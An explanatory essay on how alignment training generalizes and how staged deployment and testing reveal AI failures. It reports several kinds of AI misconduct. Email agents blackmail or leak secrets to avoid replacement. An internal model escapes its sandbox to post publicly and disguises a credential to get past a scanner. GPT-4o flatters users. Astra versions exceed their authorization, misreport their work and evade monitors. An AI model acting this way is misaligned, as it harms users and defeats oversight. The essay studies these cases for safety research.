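Midtraining is a stage between the first training on general text and the later training as an assistant. Li and colleagues used it to teach models a specification, a document of intended behaviour, that explains why a model shouldn't let fear of replacement distort its judgement. They then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone reduced it nearly as much.

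Training on conversations that included the model's step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, left misconduct at 48 and 14 percent in the two models. With far more conversations, up to 80,000, this method matched training with the documents in the second model, and both brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may therefore reduce the amount of data needed without changing how far the training ultimately carries over, but this test can't settle that because both methods score almost perfectly on it.

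Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that added the reasons for the rules and one that added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. One model twisted its own safety policy to justify harm in 20 percent of cases after training with the bare rules, 12 percent with the subrules, and 2 percent with the reasons.

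### A negative result at OpenAI

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported much less success with documents. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1 percent of the training text described AI systems that face a tempting choice and act well. On multiple-choice questions about such choices, these documents reduced bad answers from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the team had written no documents. After identical training as assistants, and with a prompt encouraging good behaviour, models trained with the documents gave bad answers to 9 percent of the first set of questions, compared with 34 percent for models trained without them.

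OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents, about 340 million tokens. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

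The effect weakened as the tests became less like the documents. On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps, especially on the questions without matching documents. In five of seven chat tests, good and bad documents led to similar behaviour, and in a sixth, the bad documents led to better behaviour. When the models acted as agents that could break rules secretly or cheat at impossible coding tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

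Models trained on either kind of document did at least as well in every chat test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggested that reading about misconduct of either kind makes the subject more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more easily. It also warned that such documents might make a model better at recognizing tests instead of better behaved.

Whether OpenAI's result contradicts Anthropic's depends on what each project did:

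| | What the documents contained | What training followed | Most distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems making choices like those in the test | General conversations, some about safety | Multiple-choice questions from another source |
| OpenAI | A selection of the same documents | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, no safety | Agents that could cheat or deceive |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AI systems | General conversations, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and other serious misconduct |
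| Li and colleagues | The reasons behind a specification | Conversations that follow the specification | Email agents facing replacement |

OpenAI's documents mostly showed AI systems choosing well, while Anthropic's described the intended character of the model itself and the reasons for it. OpenAI's model also wasn't trained on conversations that put the documents into practice. It was closest to the models Li and colleagues trained on documents alone, which also improved much less. In the seventh chat test, a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the good documents did lead to better behaviour than the bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat at coding if its training rewarded cheating.

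The two laboratories' results therefore don't contradict each other. But no experiment has varied the documents, the later training and the tests separately, so nobody knows which difference matters most. OpenAI's result shows that a model can improve at answering questions about AI behaviour without behaving better as an agent.

### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

OpenAI had more success when it rewarded good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and business. They rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of this dataset than a model that had the same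 amount of ordinary training. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three of the declines. One improvement was less deceptive tool use, although the added training didn't target behaviour with tools.

In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, including tests of deception and cheating outside medicine. On the impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. This is a large transfer from a narrow field, but a developer could not trust a system that scores 40 percent to work alone, so trustworthiness has to be measured separately from transfer.

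### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of these experiments on their own models and often used their own tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude also wrote and revised the training data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may get different results, and that a misconduct rate of zero in their tests doesn't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. People outside the companies can't retrain Claude to check the results, but some have begun to repeat the work on open models.

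de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested on a very simple habit whether giving reasons makes behaviour carry over. They trained a small model on mathematical solutions with the final answer in a box, and then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3 percent of those answers. When each training solution began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. But a sentence that only said the question came from a larger set of problems raised it to 62.5 percent, and de la Fuente and Conmy could not explain why.

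Putting a box around an answer has little to do with ethics, and the "reason" only stated the rule. Still, the result with the neutral sentence gives some reason for caution about the larger experiments. Claude's rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways at once, and none of those experiments replaced the ethical reasons with equally careful text about something else.

de la Fuente and Conmy also took two models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released and trained them further on harmless general examples. The model that had learned the specification only from conversations lost up to 88 percent of its improvement. The one that had also read the documents lost up to 39 percent. They ran this only once per model, so the exact figures could change. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports greater stability in agents that handle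 legitimate but risky requests, where 84 percent of the gain from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. A developer who updates an assistant may therefore have to measure its region of validity again, even if the update has nothing to do with values. (What happens after release is a separate source of evidence.)

### Distance inside the model

None of these experiments provided a way to predict how far the effects of training would extend. Similarity of topic is a poor predictor, since training on advice about users' dilemmas helped more than training on near-copies of the test. The model's internal representations of the situations might be a better one. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and texts that the network treats alike tend to have similar activations.

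Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used activations to predict how a bad influence spreads. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become harmful in many areas after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code or dangerous medical advice. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations for all the training prompts and averaged them into a centre c. For a new prompt with activations x, the distance was

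distance = 1 − cos(x, c),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its answers to 822 prompts from 0 to 100.

Answers were less harmful the further a prompt lay from the centre. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance rises. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The same bad content also spread 52.5 percent less on average when written as code instead of advice, which resembles the gap between chat and tool calls.

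The strong correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide the variation between single prompts, and it comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The automatic ratings correlated at only 0.60 with a person's ratings. For three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the effect because they left more room for a harmful answer. All the fine-tuning used fixed examples, without reinforcement learning.

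Li, Dai and colleagues found a more serious problem when they changed the wording of questions but not their meaning. When they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness scores of its answers spread over 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, or of the changes caused by paraphrasing, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the activations predicted both better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires harm ratings from the model after fine-tuning.

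Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, applied a similar idea to good values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open base models on one value at a time. They then presented scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and measured how training on one value changed the model's support for the others. If a model follows some other value in a share a of cases before training and a′ afterwards, the transfer to that value is

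(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 60 to 80 percent counts as 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100 percent, and a fall from 60 to 30 percent counts as −0.5.

To predict how training on one value affects another, Liu and colleagues represented each value as the difference in a model's activations between answers that support it and answers that oppose it. The similarity between two values' representations correlated with the transfer between them at 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between their written descriptions. The correlation for any such measure could not exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on value A can affect B more than training on B affects A.

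If the quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means that, of two pairs of values, the pair with more similar activations also shows greater transfer about 65 percent of the time. For similarity of descriptions, the figure is 52 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. A developer can therefore use the descriptions to predict almost nothing about which values will spread together. The activations are somewhat more useful, but she would still need to test for transfer.

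The representations also helped predict how firmly a model holds a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of one model, each on a different set of six values, then inserted a message into each conversation that made the model appear to have already acted against them. Models trained on sets with more similar representations returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But in both experiments the models chose between actions in written scenarios, so the results don't show whether the prediction holds for agents with tools.

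### Distance as the edge of a trusted region

For an assistant, the trusted region would be the situations in which its developers let it act without a check. A developer might hope to compute how far each new situation is from those in the safety training, and require a person's approval beyond some limit. This would supply the distance measure that the proofs about safe exploration and asking for help assume.

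But the limits in those proofs have to hold for every state, and a correlation shows only a tendency. If one answer in a group of 20 is disastrous and the rest are harmless, the group's average still looks good. The random tokens are more worrying, because someone who wanted to misuse an assistant could search for additions that change its behaviour in ways that can't be predicted from the distance. An agent searching for a plan that scores well might also find such cases.

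Evidence is also lacking on how the effect of good training fades with distance, which a developer needs to know to trust an assistant. Li, Dai and colleagues showed that the effect of bad training fades. Researchers could test good training with Kutasov and colleagues' data by measuring how far the advice conversations and the near-copies lie from the blackmail scenarios inside the original model. If the advice is close, distance would help explain why so little of it worked so well. If it is far away, a limit based on distance would have led Anthropic to distrust its most efficient training data.

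A developer could test the assistant on kinds of situation withheld from its training, as lava was in Lavaland, and record how far from the training situations its conduct becomes unacceptable. That limit would apply only to the version of the model tested. Using distance to choose which situations to test first is safer than using it to decide where the assistant can act unchecked, because a wrong prediction would only waste a test.

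## What staged deployment shows about reliability

Developers can test an assistant only in situations that someone has thought to set up, and users soon put it in others. Staged deployment means releasing a system to wider uses, more users or greater powers in stages, with checks between them and a way to go back. It extends a trusted region much as the safe-exploration algorithms do, but without a theorem that bounds how large each step can safely be.

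In the heated flat, suppose the boiler can't go above 22 degrees. The agent follows its straight-line value model, so it always heats to the limit, and the person is content. Each week the designer raises the limit by one degree. The person's comfort improves at 23 and 24 degrees, then drops from 10 to 8 at 25. She complains, and the designer lowers the limit to 24 again. The agent's value model is still just as wrong, but the error lowered her comfort by two points for a short time. If the designer had raised the limit to 40 after a perfect year at 22 degrees, the agent would have heated the flat to 40.

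### What widens and how to go back

A deployment can widen in several directions, each of which brings different new states:

| What widens | Example of a step | What may appear for the first time | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | From employees to the public | People with other needs, or with bad intentions | Restore the previous version |
| Tasks | From programming to personal advice | Questions on which the developer has few ratings | Block the new use |
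| Length of action | From one answer to days of unattended work | Harm from a series of steps that each look acceptable | Pause the session |
| Powers | From reading files to changing them | Damage that outlasts the session | Withdraw the permission |

An early stage of deployment can limit how many people use a model without limiting what the model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research in isolated environments, followed by internal and then external deployment. During internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, according to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The model has few users at this stage, but it may have broader access than most customers will later give it.

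Operators also have to be able to roll back a deployment before it causes harm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research system's further output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't undo anything the system has already done.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

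### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability p, and the result of one task doesn't affect another. It completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean record can't show that p is zero, but it makes high values of p implausible. The highest p that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

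If a model completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.03 percent. At 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tasks without a failure, or three days of use at full scale. A developer may be unable to collect enough evidence to justify a wide release until after that release.

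The formula also shows how fast a developer can expand. If the next stage has g times as many tasks as have been completed so far without a failure, the limit allows an average of 3g failures in that stage, however many tasks came before. A stage with ten times as many tasks could therefore average 30 failures. That may be an acceptable way to learn if each failure only annoys a customer.

If one failure could kill someone, the developer might want to keep the expected number of failures in the next stage below 0.01. To do that, g has to be 1/300, so each stage can add only a third of a percent to the total number of tasks. At that pace, doubling the total would take more than 200 clean stages, so a clean record alone can't bring such a system into wide use within a reasonable time.

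The limit of 3/n also assumes that somebody notices every failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. If a monitor catches only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Evidence is also missing when a safeguard blocks an action, because nobody learns what the system would have done without it.

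Tasks are rarely independent either. Suppose 100 employees each give a system 100 very similar tasks. In the extreme case, where all of an employee's tasks succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. OpenAI also notes that internal use reflects how its researchers work, which may differ from how other people work.

Most importantly, the new tasks have to resemble the old ones. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1 percent of the tasks in a trial but 5 percent after release. A trial of 10,000 tasks would include about ten medical questions, and even if the model succeeds on all ten, its failure rate on them could still be 26 percent. At 500,000 medical questions a day, that rate would mean about 130,000 failures a day. The density-ratio bound reflects the same problem.

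### A release that could only go forward

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early example of staged deployment. The language model could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

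OpenAI could delay the next release, but it couldn't withdraw models that people had already downloaded. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, made the same point years later when he postponed another downloadable model. He wrote in a post that once its weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The lack of reported misuse was also fairly weak evidence, since nobody could monitor what people did with their copies. And OpenAI was watching for deliberate misuse by people, so the release revealed little about whether a model had learned human values.

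### The update that users liked

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is much more informative about values. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made ChatGPT sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good before the launch. In a small A/B test, which gives groups of users different versions and compares their ratings and habits, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore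 the previous version, which took about a day.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes may have combined to cause the model's sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main training signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training favours a different answer even though neither signal has become less accurate.

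A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. More ratings reduce random error, but they don't help if people reward answers they would later think worse of. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button at the end of an answer can report that it pleased her, but not yet whether the advice worked, and she may not know what a more honest answer would have been. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

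Approval can also rise because critics have left. If 60 of 100 users like a new version and 30 of the other 40 stop using it, approval rises from 60 to 86 percent. An average can hide disagreement even when nobody leaves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) observes that no single default personality could suit all the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Staging limited the damage because OpenAI still had the earlier version and restored it within days. But a longer trial with a few users might not have prevented the launch, since those users were pleased. Somebody needed to read the conversations and judge whether the advice was good. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers, and to stop a launch if expert testers have doubts, even when the user data look good.

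### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

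In one case, the model had improved a method in a public contest for training small language models quickly. Its user had told it to report the result only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post results on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then posted the result on the public site. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and openly wrote that this was its purpose.

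OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can pause the work and prompt the user to check it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

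This is good evidence that a trial among employees can find faults before they reach the public. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. One of the misses that OpenAI classed as minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. Outsiders also don't know how many long sessions there were, which makes a few weeks without a serious incident much less informative.

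OpenAI could not fully undo the public post either. It closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but a leaked medical file would have spread the same way.

### GPT-6 Astra and the version that stayed back

OpenAI staged the deployment of its next major model by capability as well as by user. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, it had concluded that Astra reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

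OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and planned to release it to paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the head start was meant to give businesses time to fix their vulnerabilities. A few days can partly serve that purpose, but that is too short a time to reveal many rare failures.

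OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would stay within its instructions. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on an incident in which the company's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra never did. If there were 100 tests, the upper limit on Astra's rate would be 3 percent, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3 percent. Either would be a large improvement, at least in situations like the one that inspired the test.

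In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitors caught half as large a share of Astra's misconduct, they would flag it half as often even if it behaved no better than Sol. OpenAI observed evasion mainly when it instructed the model to evade, so there is no particular reason to think this happened in the simulation. Still, the comparison assumes that the monitors caught a similar share of each model's misconduct, and the number of flags can't confirm that.

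Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of problems found in tests before customers were exposed to it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but was worse than the company wanted at staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing "a trade-off".

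GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rated it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Concerns about honest reporting were one reason OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. A new version can therefore pass release checks and still be worse than the version already in use in a way the developer cares about.

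### Which failures were errors about values

Only some of these incidents show that a system had a wrong estimate of what people want:

| Incident | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Wrong estimate of what people want, because training treated momentary approval as value |
| An agent told not to send chat messages also disables security alerts | Wrong estimate of what the instruction covered |
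| The long-running model posts its result publicly | Perhaps a wrong estimate of which instruction mattered, followed by disregard for a restriction and a weakness in the isolation |
| The same model hides a credential from a scanner | Disregard for a restriction it had recognized |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorization | Either is possible |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its work | Probably another fault, since hardly anyone wants a false report |

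The security alerts case, from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, is the clearest example of a value learner's problem, because the agent followed the wording of an instruction in a situation that the person who wrote it hadn't considered. Better data about what people mean could help with such errors. It would do little for the model that openly wrote that it was getting around the scanner. That model needed better training in how to act, or stronger barriers.

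Behaviour alone may not show why an agent exceeds its authorization, as with the assistant that blackmails someone. Developers could ask the model beforehand, in a separate conversation, whether the user would approve of the action. If it usually answers no and then takes the action anyway, more ratings of such actions are unlikely to be enough to correct the behaviour.

### What a successful stage can hide

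Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of people an agent can harm. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer testing an early version. The early stages of a deployment protect outsiders only if the system can't reach them. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since cut its most capable models off from the internet during training.

A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a system completes 10,000 simulated tasks without a failure but recognizes 95 percent of them as artificial. Only the other 500 show how it behaves when it does not recognize a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 0.6 percent rather than 0.03 percent. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi argues that if a model recognizes tests more often but scores about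 the same, safety is getting worse.

Models can behave better in real use than in tests, as well as worse. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they overestimated the rate of failure.

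Real use removes only part of the problem, because a system could behave well while it is weak and closely watched, then badly once it has more power. Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The same pattern can occur without deception, as with the heating agent and its limited boiler. In both cases, each new power creates states for which the earlier record has no evidence.

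The people who judge the system may change too. If an assistant accustoms its users to flattery, their approval will rise from stage to stage while the advice gets no better. Developers could test for this by randomly assigning willing users to the old or new version for several months, then asking both groups to rate the same conversations. If users of the new version rated flattering answers higher than the other group did, the new version would have changed their standard for judging answers. The test can't show which group's standard is better.

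### Why developers still need evidence from use

These objections would matter less if tests could reproduce real use before anyone was exposed to the system, and developers have made progress on this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, takes the beginnings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next answer. Auditors can then count unwanted answers and look for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.

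The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5.4 without seeing results from actual use, and they checked the method retrospectively on three earlier releases. It was right 92 percent of the time about whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A developer could have used the method to look for flattery in the GPT-4o update, but only if someone had thought of flattery or noticed it among the answers.

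But the beginning of each conversation comes from people talking to an older model. The simulation can't show how they would have replied to the new model, or what they would use it for once they knew it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Any sample of the earlier conversations would have underrepresented that use.

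Agents with tools are harder to simulate, because their actions change the files and accounts they work with. The digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations and can run a batch of 100 in under ten minutes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the simulation has caught broken tool calls, but that it replaces any tool that would change something with an imitation. The effects of such changes therefore remain untested. Even for behaviour the simulation covers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent after one batch with no failures.

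The long-running model is probably the best argument for limited release, because employees found faults in it that no existing test had covered. OpenAI also reports that improving the model on tests based on those incidents made it safer in actual use. Developers can learn from use what to test, then use those tests to check a fix without repeating the harm. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they can also learn enough from tests to decide against a release.

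A company that profits from wider use may still read an ambiguous result too favourably, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. Their reports could make the evidence easier to trust, though OpenAI still decides what to release.

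A successful stage justifies some next steps more than others. An assistant that has drafted a million emails without a serious complaint can reasonably keep drafting them for similar people, especially if they read each draft before sending it. But those drafts give little evidence about whether it should be allowed to delete old emails, because none of them involved deleting anything. The developer could first let it move emails to a folder from which people can restore them, and wait long enough for someone to notice if an email they need is missing.

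## Whether a value learner would do research before acting in new states

In a staged deployment, people decide when a system can try something new and what they need to find out first. A capable agent could do some of this work itself through research-based expansion, which means studying people, and how its actions would affect them, before entering states where its value model may be wrong. For example, before trying 40 degrees, the agent in the heated flat could read about how the human body copes with heat, ask the person about warm places she has stayed in, and suggest an hour at 25.

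Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that a sufficiently capable value learner would do research before acting in new states on its own initiative. If he is right, an agent's caution about its value model would improve along with its ability to do science, and designers wouldn't have to build in that caution separately.

### From scientific skill to caution about values

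Dearnaley's argument covers only value learners that can do scientific research about as well as skilled people. He uses "value learner" to mean an agent that tries to bring about outcomes it is confident people will prefer. He expects disaster from an equally capable agent with a hand-written utility function.

Dearnaley starts from the premise that an agent can't do science without knowing where its models stop holding. Chemistry follows from quantum physics in principle, but chemists can rarely do the full calculation, so they use approximations that work within limits. Biologists, psychologists and economists use other models, with other limits. A researcher who applied each model everywhere would keep getting wrong answers. Dearnaley concludes that an agent that did this would be too poor a scientist to threaten humanity.

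An agent may become skilled at sciences like chemistry without becoming very skilled at social science, which includes modeling human values. A chemist who goes beyond the limits of her model soon gets a failed experiment, whereas an agent that goes beyond the limits of its value model finds out only if people notice the harm and object. This weakens the premise that an agent careful about the limits of its chemistry should be just as careful about the limits of its surveys.

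The next premise is that an agent should expect strong optimization to go wrong under Knightian uncertainty, when it doesn't know which model applies or whether the right one is among those it is considering. An agent that knows the odds, as in roulette, can calculate what a bet is worth, but under Knightian uncertainty its estimate depends partly on guesswork. Acting on a wrong model is a bit like acting at random, and random changes to a place that people have arranged to suit themselves usually make it worse. In Dearnaley's example, someone who throws grenades around a city at random will hardly ever improve it.

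The optimizer's curse adds to the problem, because the best-looking of many uncertain plans is probably overrated. Dearnaley would subtract a margin from each estimate, about two standard deviations for 40 independent plans and more for a larger number. Suppose the agent estimates the value of a familiar plan at 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that of an unfamiliar one at 9, with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 4 for the familiar plan and 3 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent chooses the familiar plan.

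This is milder than planning for the worst hypothesis on the list. Dearnaley expects errors to push results towards what chance would produce, which on a test with five answers per question is a score of 20 percent. Someone who knew all the answers and deliberately scored zero would do better after forgetting a few. Similarly, throwing grenades at random might improve a minefield by setting off the mines. But situations worse than chance would produce are rare, and usually exist because an enemy made them, so an agent should normally expect its errors to do harm.

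Dearnaley concludes that a value learner will stay in states where it trusts both its model of the world and its model of human values, except for cautious experiments and desperate gambles. Once it has made the improvements available in those states, it can do more good only by expanding the set of states where it trusts both models. It therefore has a reason to study people, whatever their values turn out to be.

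He inferred that asking people could become the slowest step in technological progress, because an advanced AI system might invent things much faster than it could find out whether people wanted them. The delay would vary by subject. People's views on the acceptable side effects of a cancer cure are probably easier to establish than their views on how AI systems might take over the work of governments.

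### The basin of attraction

One round of research won't remove every error, so the agent has to keep improving. Dearnaley claims that value learning has a "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts with values close enough to people's would find and correct its remaining errors, so its designers wouldn't have to get everything right at the first attempt.

To do research before acting in new states, a value learner has to be willing to change how it judges outcomes. It has to understand that it can't use its present standard to decide whether to change that standard, because the answer would always be no. It also has to care about what people want, and its research has to remove errors faster than it introduces them.

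Dearnaley thinks argument could persuade a capable agent of much of this. The argument is that a tool's purpose is what its makers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake, and that people made the AI system too. But an agent can understand its purpose without adopting it. Dearnaley accepts that the agent must care about people's wishes from the start, so it must already be roughly aligned in this respect.

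He also admitted that he knew of no way to build such an agent from deep neural networks alone. He thought it would probably also need equations, software and statistical tools to keep track of several kinds of uncertainty and check the limits of its models. Language-model agents now use such tools, but an agent with a statistics program may not consult it before acting, or may not accept the result.

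### What a study is worth

Suppose an agent has a known option worth 4. A new option is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. If the agent has to choose immediately, the new option's expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11,

so it keeps the known option. Now suppose that a study costing 1 would reveal for certain whether the new option is good. The agent would take the new option if the result was favourable and keep the known one otherwise, for an expected value of

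0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4.

The study more than doubles what the agent can expect. But a study that is right only 80 percent of the time, whichever kind of option it is testing, leads to these outcomes:

| Result of the study | Probability | Value before the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, and the option is good | 0.72 | 10 |
| Favourable, but the option is bad | 0.02 | −200 |
| Unfavourable, so the agent keeps the known option | 0.26 | 4 |

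The average is 4.24, or 3.24 after subtracting 1 for the study, which is worse than staying put. The 2 percent chance of a false reassurance cancels most of the benefit. The study is worth doing only if it is correct at least about 83 percent of the time.

Two studies can succeed where one fails. If each is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the agent goes ahead only when both are favourable, the expected value is 4.64 after paying for both. If they always make the same errors, it is 2.24. Repeating a survey with the same misleading question is therefore a waste of money, and an agent would do better to combine a survey with a small trial or with reports from people who have lived in similar conditions. (People's answers about unfamiliar states have errors of their own.)

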